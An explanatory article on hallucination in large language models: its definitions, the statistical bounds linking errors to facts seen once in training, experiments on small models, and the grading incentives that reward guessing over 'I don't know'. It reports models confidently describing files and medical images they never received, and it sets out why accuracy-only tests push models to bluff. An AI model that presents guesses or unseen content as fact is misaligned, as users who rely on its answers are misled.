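# Hallucination in large language models: causes, measured rates, and why stateless generation makes errors hard to catch

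## What a hallucination is and how a language model writes an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by estimating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large collection of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it consists of what researchers call hallucinations, which are plausible statements presented as fact that are false or have no support in any source. These read just like the correct statements. One example is a court case that never took place, complete with parties and a docket number. Another is a wrong date of birth given with no sign of doubt.

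Birthdays make a convenient test because each question has exactly one right answer, and a model can't work it out by reasoning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the day and month of first author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. When asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and university, and none gave the right title or year.

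### From the question to the answer

Software first splits the birthday question into tokens, the units of text that a model works with. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be split into several. These tokens are added to the context, which is all the text available to the model as it writes: the operator's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier words.

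The other ingredient is the weights, the numbers fixed by training that hold whatever the model has learned. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion of them. Whatever the model has learned about a person is spread across numbers that are also used for every other subject, so there is no table of birthdays for the software to look up.

From the context and the weights, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, that is, the chance that this token comes next. If the question is about Albert Einstein, nearly all the probability should settle on 14 March, because the training text repeats that date so often. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get such frequently mentioned facts wrong. For an obscure person no date stands out. The request for a day and a month still makes a two-digit number very likely, so the probability spreads over many possible days. Software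 then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again. A "03" comes out first, then a hyphen, then a month. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here *c* is the context at the start and $w_i$ is the *i*-th token of the answer.

The random draw explains why three attempts could give three different dates. Operators can adjust how random it is, usually with two controls, temperature and top-p, which Šekrst (2026) describes in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*. At temperature *T*, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If one token is twice as likely as another, it becomes four times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 and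 only about 1.4 times as likely at a temperature of 2. Top-p limits the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a chosen share of the total probability. A low temperature would have made the three birthdays agree more often, but it would not have made them correct.

The same word-by-word loop produces Einstein's birthday and the three wrong ones for Kalai, and the right and wrong dates look alike on the screen. Kalai and colleagues think that, from a purely statistical point of view, the order in which words are produced matters less than what the model learned about which answers are probable. They put less blame on the model starting a sentence it cannot finish, since human speakers also produce one word at a time.

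### Training, reasoning and retrieval

A model learns those probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, it predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels showing which statements are true, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training leads to errors on rare facts, such as birthdays, even when every training sentence is true.

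Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for answers that pass some test. According to Kalai and colleagues, such methods have reduced certain falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 gave a date in response to the birthday prompt, even though the prompt practically invited it to abstain.

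Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are ordinary tokens from the same loop, and they help because they enter the context, so the final answer can build on them. Some products use this extra step only for certain questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones and a router that picks between them. Reasoning does little to help a model recall a birthday unless it leads the model to abstain or search.

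Search is the usual form of retrieval. Software fetches documents from the web or a database and places them in the context before the model answers, so that the model can copy a date from a page instead of relying on its weights. Retrieval does not change the weights, so the model won't have the page at the next call unless the software supplies it again. Retrieval gives an answer a possible source, but the answer may not match the source, and the source may be wrong. Definitions of hallucination differ in how they treat these two errors.

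### Competing definitions

Researchers have never agreed on what "hallucination" means. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and an audit of 103 publications on language processing that found the meaning shifted.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where around 2019 it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied the term to passages that the original document did not support, even if those passages were true. When chatbots arrived, people began asking them questions without supplying any document, and "hallucination" widened to mean fluent text that is factually wrong.

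In everyday use today, a hallucination is a false statement about the world. OpenAI, for example, calls hallucinations "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This definition fits the birthday case and most of what users complain about, but applying it requires someone to know the truth. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) states that factuality requires an external oracle, meaning an authority outside the model that settles what is correct. A birth register can do that for a date, but there may be no such authority for a disputed question in history or medicine.

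A different definition compares the answer with the text supplied to the model. Under this definition, an intrinsic or in-context hallucination is a statement that the text contradicts or does not support. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is still an intrinsic hallucination because it departs from the text. This definition is useful when, for example, a lawyer wants to know what a contract contains, including its errors.

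When no source text is supplied, a model's output can be compared with what the model learned in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. It is also called an in-parameter hallucination, after the model's parameters, or weights. In one example, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and describes its unique collections of novels. This definition has the advantage of requiring only the model's training data, not an outside judge of truth, but outsiders can seldom inspect that data. Bang and colleagues therefore assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and they also ask about things that do not exist.

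*Innovation* (2026) describes a mathematical framework, which goes back to earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, that defines a fact as any statement the distribution of training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it can generate statements absent from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's errors therefore count as facts, and any truth it omits counts as a hallucination. The definition is useful for proving theorems but doesn't help someone check whether a medical answer is true.

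The meanings of these labels have changed. Šekrst describes the older usage, from research on summaries. If the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic, much as it would be now. But "extrinsic" then meant anything the source could not confirm, such as an added remark that China had begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. That definition did not involve training data. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" differently, for output that contradicts either the training data or external reality. A count of "extrinsic hallucinations" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

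Liu and colleagues try to bring all of this under one scheme. They ask every evaluator to state a reference world *W* (what counts as true), a view *V* (which part of it the model can see) and a conflict policy *P* (which source wins when two disagree). One then breaks the answer *y* into its separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each as true, false or unknown. The answer hallucinates if at least one claim is false:

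$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}$$

where *x* is the input and *T* is the function that does the marking. Their test case is Sherlock Holmes. A passage in the context gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. If the passage is the reference world, the reply is a hallucination. If the real world is, the reply is correct.

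However, the scheme does not count claims marked "unknown" as hallucinations. In another of their examples, the model says that Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, has a population of two million. They mark this claim unknown because no document settles the figure, yet many people would call a specific but unsupported number a hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes content without reliable grounding, meaning support in an identifiable source. That definition is more useful for anyone deciding whether to rely on a sentence.

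It also matters that the model presents the statement as fact. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" and "X is true" as the same claim. A model that labels 3 July as a pure guess has guessed badly, but it has not misled anyone about how much evidence it had.

### Errors that are close to hallucination

An outdated fact is the mildest of these. Bang and colleagues imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked after the 2024 Paris Games about the most recent Summer Olympics, it names the 2021 Tokyo Games. They classify this as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination because the answer agrees with the training data, but OpenAI's definition would count it as a hallucination. The distinction is useful in practice because an up-to-date document can correct an outdated answer. Abstention can stop the model from inventing a bookstore,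 but it adds no knowledge.

The definitions disagree more sharply about popular myths. Training text contains many of them, and a model may repeat one because many people wrote it down. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and treat it as one of several causes of error. Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination, because the training data support the statement. They complain that researchers often mistake TruthfulQA, a well-known test, for a hallucination benchmark when it measures factuality. On the broad definition, a repeated myth counts as a hallucination because it is false and the model presents it as fact. Unlike an invented date, the myth came from people, and somebody could in principle trace it.

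In a reasoning error, the facts are right but the conclusion is wrong. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for agents, which are models that act on web pages or files. In their example, an agent has to press the Submit button on a payment form that has only two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". An agent that says it will press Submit has hallucinated a button, while one that describes both buttons correctly but presses the wrong one has made a planning error. They would also exclude answers in which the model may register its own uncertainty but training or prompting has pushed it to sound confident. This exclusion is hard to justify because their formula evaluates only the claims in the output, so a wrong birthday fails it whatever the cause. Kalai and colleagues also argue that training that rewards confident guesses is a main reason hallucinations persist. It seems better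 to define hallucination by what the model states and to investigate the causes separately.

A liar makes a statement they believe is false and wants the listener to believe it. Nothing in the birthday example suggests that DeepSeek-V3 had the correct date available and withheld it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, treats the absence of intent as the main difference between AI hallucinations and the misinformation that people spread, and notes that remedies designed for human deceivers may not work for hallucinations.

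### "Bullshit" and "confabulation"

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word and prefer "bullshit", which Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* defines as speech produced with indifference to truth. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, so bullshit need not be false. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's post *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the bullshitter misrepresents "his enterprise". The post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They argue, in Müller and colleagues' summary, that because a model is indifferent to truth, it makes no sense to describe its errors as misperceptions.

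The argument is appealing because no step in the token loop checks whether the output is true, but it is less clear how widely it applies. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that a model can bullshit, meaning that it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But Fisher argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this, and that the tendency depends on how the particular model is made. A system that checks a date against a register before giving it differs from one that samples a likely token. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) keeps the concept but distinguishes it from hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and proposes an index to measure bullshit.

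The label also has a practical problem. If indifference to truth is a property of the model, the label applies to the correct birthday for Einstein as much as to the three wrong ones for Kalai. It may describe the model fairly, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of two dates to trust.

"Confabulation" is the milder alternative. In psychology it means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without meaning to deceive. According to *Confabulation* (2024), the word has gained ground because it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, as "hallucination" does, is more considerate towards people with mental illness, and signals more clearly that there was no malice. The same paper concedes that both words come from psychiatry and treat software like a person. The word "gap" may also mislead by suggesting that something unusual happens when an answer is wrong, whereas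 the model generates right and wrong answers in the same way. Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots do not hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that none of these metaphors helps anyone understand factual mistakes.

They may well be right about the metaphors, but "hallucination" is now the standard term in research papers, product documentation and newspapers. Liu and colleagues call attempts to ban it unrealistic. The term does little harm as long as nobody takes it to mean that the model sees anything.

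### Hard cases

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, and the model answers 10 September when asked for it. By OpenAI's arithmetic, this guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If it is right, it is not a hallucination under the definition about the world, and a test with an answer key will award a point. Under the definition about training data, it is still a hallucination because it is as unsupported as the 364 wrong answers would have been. It also counts under the broad definition, because it is unsupported and presented as fact. However, an outside observer would almost never find out that the answer was unsupported.

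An answer that includes a citation can be right about the subject and wrong about the source. For example, it might correctly state a drug's side effects but cite a journal article that does not exist. Citing the article implies that it exists, so the answer contains one true claim and one false one. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, a single false claim means the whole answer counts as a hallucination. An evaluator who scores each claim separately would mark it half right.

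The error is arguably worse when the article exists but contains nothing about side effects. The link works and the authors are real, so only someone who opens the article and reads it will notice that it doesn't support the statement. Müller and colleagues write that a citation is "easier to display than to verify", and worry that citing sources may raise users' trust more than it raises reliability.

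Conversely, an answer can match its source perfectly when the source is false. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which puts generated answers above search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were factual. Shao, who reports the case, treats it as a hallucination. Under the in-context definition it is not one, because the answer agreed with the retrieved page. How to judge such an answer depends largely on what the user asked for. "According to this article, bees power computers" is an accurate summary of a false document. But a person who types a question into a search engine wants to know about the world, and "bees power computers" is a false statement about it.

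Unlike the other cases, miscounted letters show that a model can hallucinate even when the question contains the information needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is 1, but in ten trials it returned 2 or 3, and other chatbots went as high as 6 and 7. Kalai and colleagues class the error as intrinsic because it conflicts with the question itself. A gap in knowledge does not explain it. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the individual letters are not directly visible. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counted letters reliably by first spelling the word out, which put each letter into the context. The wrong count is a hallucination under the broad definition, but the same method would not fix a wrong birthday, because the date is not in the question.

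A model can write a confident analysis of a file it never received. In *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an essay by Claude that lists ordinary causes: an upload fails, a scanned PDF has no text layer, or a link leads to a login page. The user sees an attachment on the screen, but the context contains only a request for a summary and perhaps a filename. From these, the model can still generate a typical summary of a document with that name.

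The best measurements concern missing images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about pictures they were not given, in twenty categories from medicine to everyday scenes. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to a prompt, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and the rate also depends heavily on the test. According to Hetzscholdt's essay, OpenAI's own trials with deleted images gave rates of 86.7% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5.

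Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose brain scans, chest X-rays, heart tracings, pathology slides and photographs of skin without supplying the images, 200 times for each type. The answers reported disease far more often than a normal finding, and heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) offers an explanation. Training data never contain a question whose image is missing, so the model doesn't learn what to do in that situation and fills in the image that the question makes likely. The likely image shows disease because pictures tend to enter collections when they show something noteworthy.

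Asadi and colleagues call this error a "mirage" because the model invents the setting itself. They reserve "hallucination" for invented details within a valid setting, such as a made-up citation in an essay. A reader can check a doubtful detail against a real scan, but here there is no scan, and the model is wrong about what input it had. The broad definition of hallucination still covers this case, because "the image shows a nodule" is plausible, unsupported and presented as fact.

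A mirage can still lead to the right answer. On six widely used tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy when the images were removed. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked for its best guess than when it answered as though it had seen one.

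## Why learning from text produces false statements

A model that predicts its training text well will write some false sentences, even if every sentence it learned from was true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves this for facts that follow no pattern. Its example is the claim that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" works well in a phone keyboard, but if a program writes whole sentences from such predictions, most of its statements about what people had for lunch will be false.

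In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Using a model to judge statements

The newer proof links writing true statements to the seemingly easier task of telling true statements from false ones. If a model is bad at telling them apart, the proof gives a minimum for how often it writes false ones.

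Let $X$ be a finite set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that gives every error zero probability. The trained model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, $\mathrm{err}=\hat p(E)$, is the probability that it generates an error.

Now imagine a quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of its items come from the training distribution and carry the label "valid". The other half are errors picked at random, each as likely as any other. Any language model can take this quiz without further training, because software can compute the probability that the model gives to any text. The rule is to mark a text $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. The share of quiz items that this rule marks wrongly is $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.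 For any model,

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, and $T$ is the set of texts that the rule marks as valid. The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$, is the gap between how often the model writes texts from $T$ and how often they occur in the training distribution. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration.

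The factor of 2 comes from the two possible mistakes on the quiz. If the rule accepts an error, that error has a probability of $1/(2|E|)$ on the quiz, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as often. If the rule rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of its output. But if the model is calibrated, rejected texts as a group must be about as common in its output as in the training distribution, and any part of that share above $|V|/|E|$ must consist of errors.

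The inequality can be nearly tight. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in training and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half the quiz, so the misclassification rate is 1/2, and $\delta$ is zero because the rule accepts nothing. The bound is then 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

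A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, which is consistent with the inequality. If the training distribution gives a date 95% of the time and "I don't know" 5% of the time, such a model has a $\delta$ of 0.95, and the bound falls below zero. But the model predicts its training text badly, so pretraining would push it away from that behaviour.

### Facts that appear only once

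To get a figure for real questions, we need to know how badly the model does on the quiz. Kalai and colleagues work this out for what they call arbitrary facts, where each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of candidates and independently of every other question. Memorising a thousand birthdays, for example, doesn't help someone guess the next one.

If the answer to a question never appeared in training, the model cannot depend on it. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats the right answer as if it were picked after training. Every candidate then has the same chance of being right, so the rule that classifies candidates as right or wrong does no better on average than a coin toss, whichever ones it accepts. The misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly half the probability that a question's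 answer was missing from the training data.

Good-Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how much is missing from a sample, though it can't list what is missing. It uses the share of the sample made up of things seen exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next thing will be new. For example, if a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 15 are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 15%. This is because if we set one of the 100 aside at random and treat it as the next catch, its species is absent from the other 99 only if it is one of those 15.

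Kalai and Vempala call the matching figure for facts the monofact rate, and the later papers call it the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. It is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

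where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The term with $N$ allows for luck in which examples ended up in the training data.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The singleton rate is then 0.2. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.0055, and the third term is about 0.0146. If $\delta$ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of its answers wrong. With only 1,000 statements, the third term alone is 2.4, so the bound is far below zero and useless. At a singleton rate of 20%, the bound is positive only above about 330,000 statements. The *Nature* version renumbers the theorem but keeps the same constants, so the example holds for both versions.

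Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple model that memorises every answer it has seen. For unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training text would and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. This model is perfectly calibrated, and in the example it errs at most 20.1% of the time. The singleton rate therefore nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve in this setting.

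Kalai and Vempala's original bound was much weaker for birthdays. At the same 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods from the monofact rate. Birthdays have one true date for every 364 false ones, so the subtracted term is 0.82, and a monofact rate of 20% gives a lower bound below zero. The bound suits cases like the tuna sandwich, where the false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones.

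### Birthdays, spelling and letter counts

Large models almost never misspell common words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. A model that has learned these patterns can reject "Greatings" without having seen that mistake before. Kalai and colleagues compare this with sorting pet photographs. With enough labelled pictures, a program learns to tell cats from dogs. If the labels gave each pet's birthday instead, the program would keep making errors however advanced it was, because photographs contain no information about birthdays.

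Capital cities are as arbitrary as birthdays, but they appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. This low error rate doesn't strictly follow from the theorem, which only gives a minimum, and a minimum near zero doesn't rule out a high error rate.

Models miscount letters because tokens represent the problem poorly, not because a fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which chose each word from the previous two. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model continues them the same way and gets "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, because "She" and "He" fall outside the two words the model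 uses.

The theorem does not explain invented references, one of the best-known forms of hallucination. Authors list their papers on personal pages, in CVs and in indexes, so few titles should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often made up articles and books. Kalai and Vempala conclude that these errors are not statistically necessary and suggest that limited capacity may cause them, which is a reasonable guess. A model has to store titles in the same weights as everything else, and a plain database built from the same text would be more reliable.

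### How realistic the premises are

The assumption of error-free training data looks the least realistic, but it makes the result stronger, because false training text would give the model more errors to repeat. Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact can be worded in only one way and that the training data contain the same mix of questions that users ask. They expect even more errors where these assumptions fail.

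The assumption that facts are independent matters more. Kalai and Vempala point out that their bound weakens if the world contains many "predictable eaters", people who have the same lunch every day. Much biographical information is also predictable. A first name can help predict someone's decade of birth, and a job title can help predict their degree. A model that learns these patterns will guess better than chance, so the singleton rate will overstate its errors. The day and month of someone's birth, however, are nearly independent of other facts.

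The 20% in the example is hypothetical. Kalai and Vempala give reasons to expect that a substantial share of facts appear only once in training data, but they don't measure that share. People who assemble training data try to remove duplicates, and public meeting notes are full of details that nobody repeats. In many natural distributions, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, no matter how large the sample is. If that holds for facts, collecting more text would add facts without lowering the singleton rate.

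The rest of the argument depends on the model being calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give a short and convincing argument that pretraining should make it so. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over training texts. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of all texts that the quiz rule accepts by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities so that they again sum to one. The slope of the loss at $s=1$ has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a slight change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment should therefore end pretraining with a small $\delta$.

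Post-training optimises other things, and OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore applies to the pretrained model, while people mostly use the assistant built from it. Kalai and Vempala regard the loss of calibration as a trade-off for fewer hallucinations. The bound explains where the errors start, but not why so many remain in the assistant.

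### Testing the theorem on small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. Each model then generated 10,000 records. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have had to reach nearly 100%. The bigram models hallucinated less than that because their calibration worsened as one-off facts became more common, which is consistent with the bound.

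A bigram model can also join parts of two true records into a false one. After the genre "drama", for example, it may add the year of any drama in the data. With a fixed number of training records, more repetition leaves fewer distinct films to mix up. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect the theorem predicts, but it can't fully separate errors caused by missing facts from those caused by a poor model.

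Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small Transformer models, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer facts appeared only once in the training data. Miao and Kearns also deliberately worsened calibration. In one run with T5-Small, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training, and hallucinations fell by about 40% while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level. The repetition makes the model overconfident about some facts, so it generates statements about poorly learned facts less often.

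The effect was less consistent in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots. Repetition late in training increased their hallucinations, and repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10%. Worse calibration alone evidently isn't enough, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start bringing up the repeated facts unprompted. The *Nature* paper cites the study as largely confirming its theory. The study's listed reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so independent replication on larger models would be useful.

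### False text, unfamiliar facts and strong associations

A model is less likely to invent a person's birthday if its training text mentions the true date many times. But repetition also makes a model more likely to copy myths and other errors from that text. Post-training can still correct some of the errors that developers know about.

Fine-tuning can introduce errors even when the added facts are true. In a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, cited by Kalai and colleagues, training on new information lowered the hallucination rate at first and raised it later. Kang and colleagues, cited by Miao and Kearns, similarly found that unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning lead to more hallucination. Such examples probably reward the model for stating facts its weights do not yet contain, which teaches it to answer even when its weights don't contain the answer. If so, a company that trains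 a model on its own documents could make it less reliable on other subjects.

In other cases the model has the right fact but gives the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two similar candidates. A detail in each description rules out one candidate. For example, if the description says that a physicist did not formulate special relativity, the answer should be Enrico Fermi rather than Albert Einstein. Without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini's score may be biased because Gemini helped write the questions.

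Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time. In 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly, so missing knowledge can't explain most of these mistakes. When the researchers put full profiles of both candidates into the context, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

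A similar pattern appeared in 500 everyday choices, where error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. The motivating example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that were frequent in pretraining, such as the link between short distances and walking. Their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence that the errors exist. Their mathematical model builds in much of the conclusion by assuming that, once the two options are fixed, the rest of the prompt does not change their relative plausibility. Every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous names is not the cause. Hu and colleagues suggest that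 the association is between a person and a particular award, post or field, but testing that would require counts from the training data, which they did not have.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a much broader conclusion by a different route. They define a hallucination as any output that differs from the correct output $f(s)$ for an input $s$. Then they list every model at every stage of training as $\hat h_0, \hat h_1, \dots$ and every possible question as $s_0, s_1, \dots$, and define the correct answers so that

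$$f(s_i) \ne \hat h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Model 0 is wrong about question 0, model 1 about question 1, and so on down the diagonal of the table. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions. The proof holds for any architecture, training data or prompting method.

The mathematics is sound, but the "correct answers" are correct only by definition, and Xu and colleagues defined them to disagree with the models. They argue that the conclusion carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. That would require people to care about the function they constructed, and the proof gives no reason to think they do. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Programmers ask this when they check whether a loop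 will terminate. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer it correctly for all programs, and Mohsin and colleagues prove that any model answering yes or no to every such question must be wrong infinitely often.

A model can answer infinitely many questions wrongly and still almost never err in practice. *Hallucination is Inevitable* guarantees errors for the *k*-th model only from the *k*-th question onwards, and *k* may be larger than the number of questions anyone will ever ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) focuses on how often errors occur, as its title indicates.

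Kalai and colleagues object on different grounds. They describe a system made of a question-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Under the definition used by Xu and colleagues, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, and the theorem of Mohsin and colleagues allows only yes or no. Both results show that no model can answer every question correctly, but a model can fall short of that without stating falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues have the stronger argument under the ordinary meaning of "hallucination". Kalai and Vempala also write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because it applies only to calibrated models, although their paper's title suggests otherwise.

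*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that avoiding errors on yes-or-no questions can require a program to abstain even when a correct answer exists. No program can answer "yes" to every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove and "no" to every statement it can disprove, even if any answer is allowed for statements it can neither prove nor disprove. A program that always replies with "yes", "no" or an abstention, and never errs, must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. This limit does not apply in simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm can settle every question. It also does not apply to any finite list of questions, such as everyone's birthday, because a table could hold all the answers and a program could say when it found no entry.

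## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model can answer "I don't know" instead of guessing someone's birthday, but most tests score that answer no higher than a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why so many errors from pretraining survive post-training.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

If a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero. For an unknown birthday, *p* is about 1/365. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses scores about 3 points and makes about 997 false statements, while a model that always abstains scores zero and makes no false statements.

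Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining for any set of beliefs about the right answer, as long as the grader gives only 0 or 1 and abstentions always get 0. The list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them earns the point, so at least one must have a positive chance of being right. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that search the web, which still do better by guessing when the search finds nothing.

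Students face the same incentive in an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. This kind of scoring also discourages vague but true answers. "Sometime in autumn" is correct for Adam Kalai's birthday, but a grader looking for a date would give it no points, while "30 September" might earn one.

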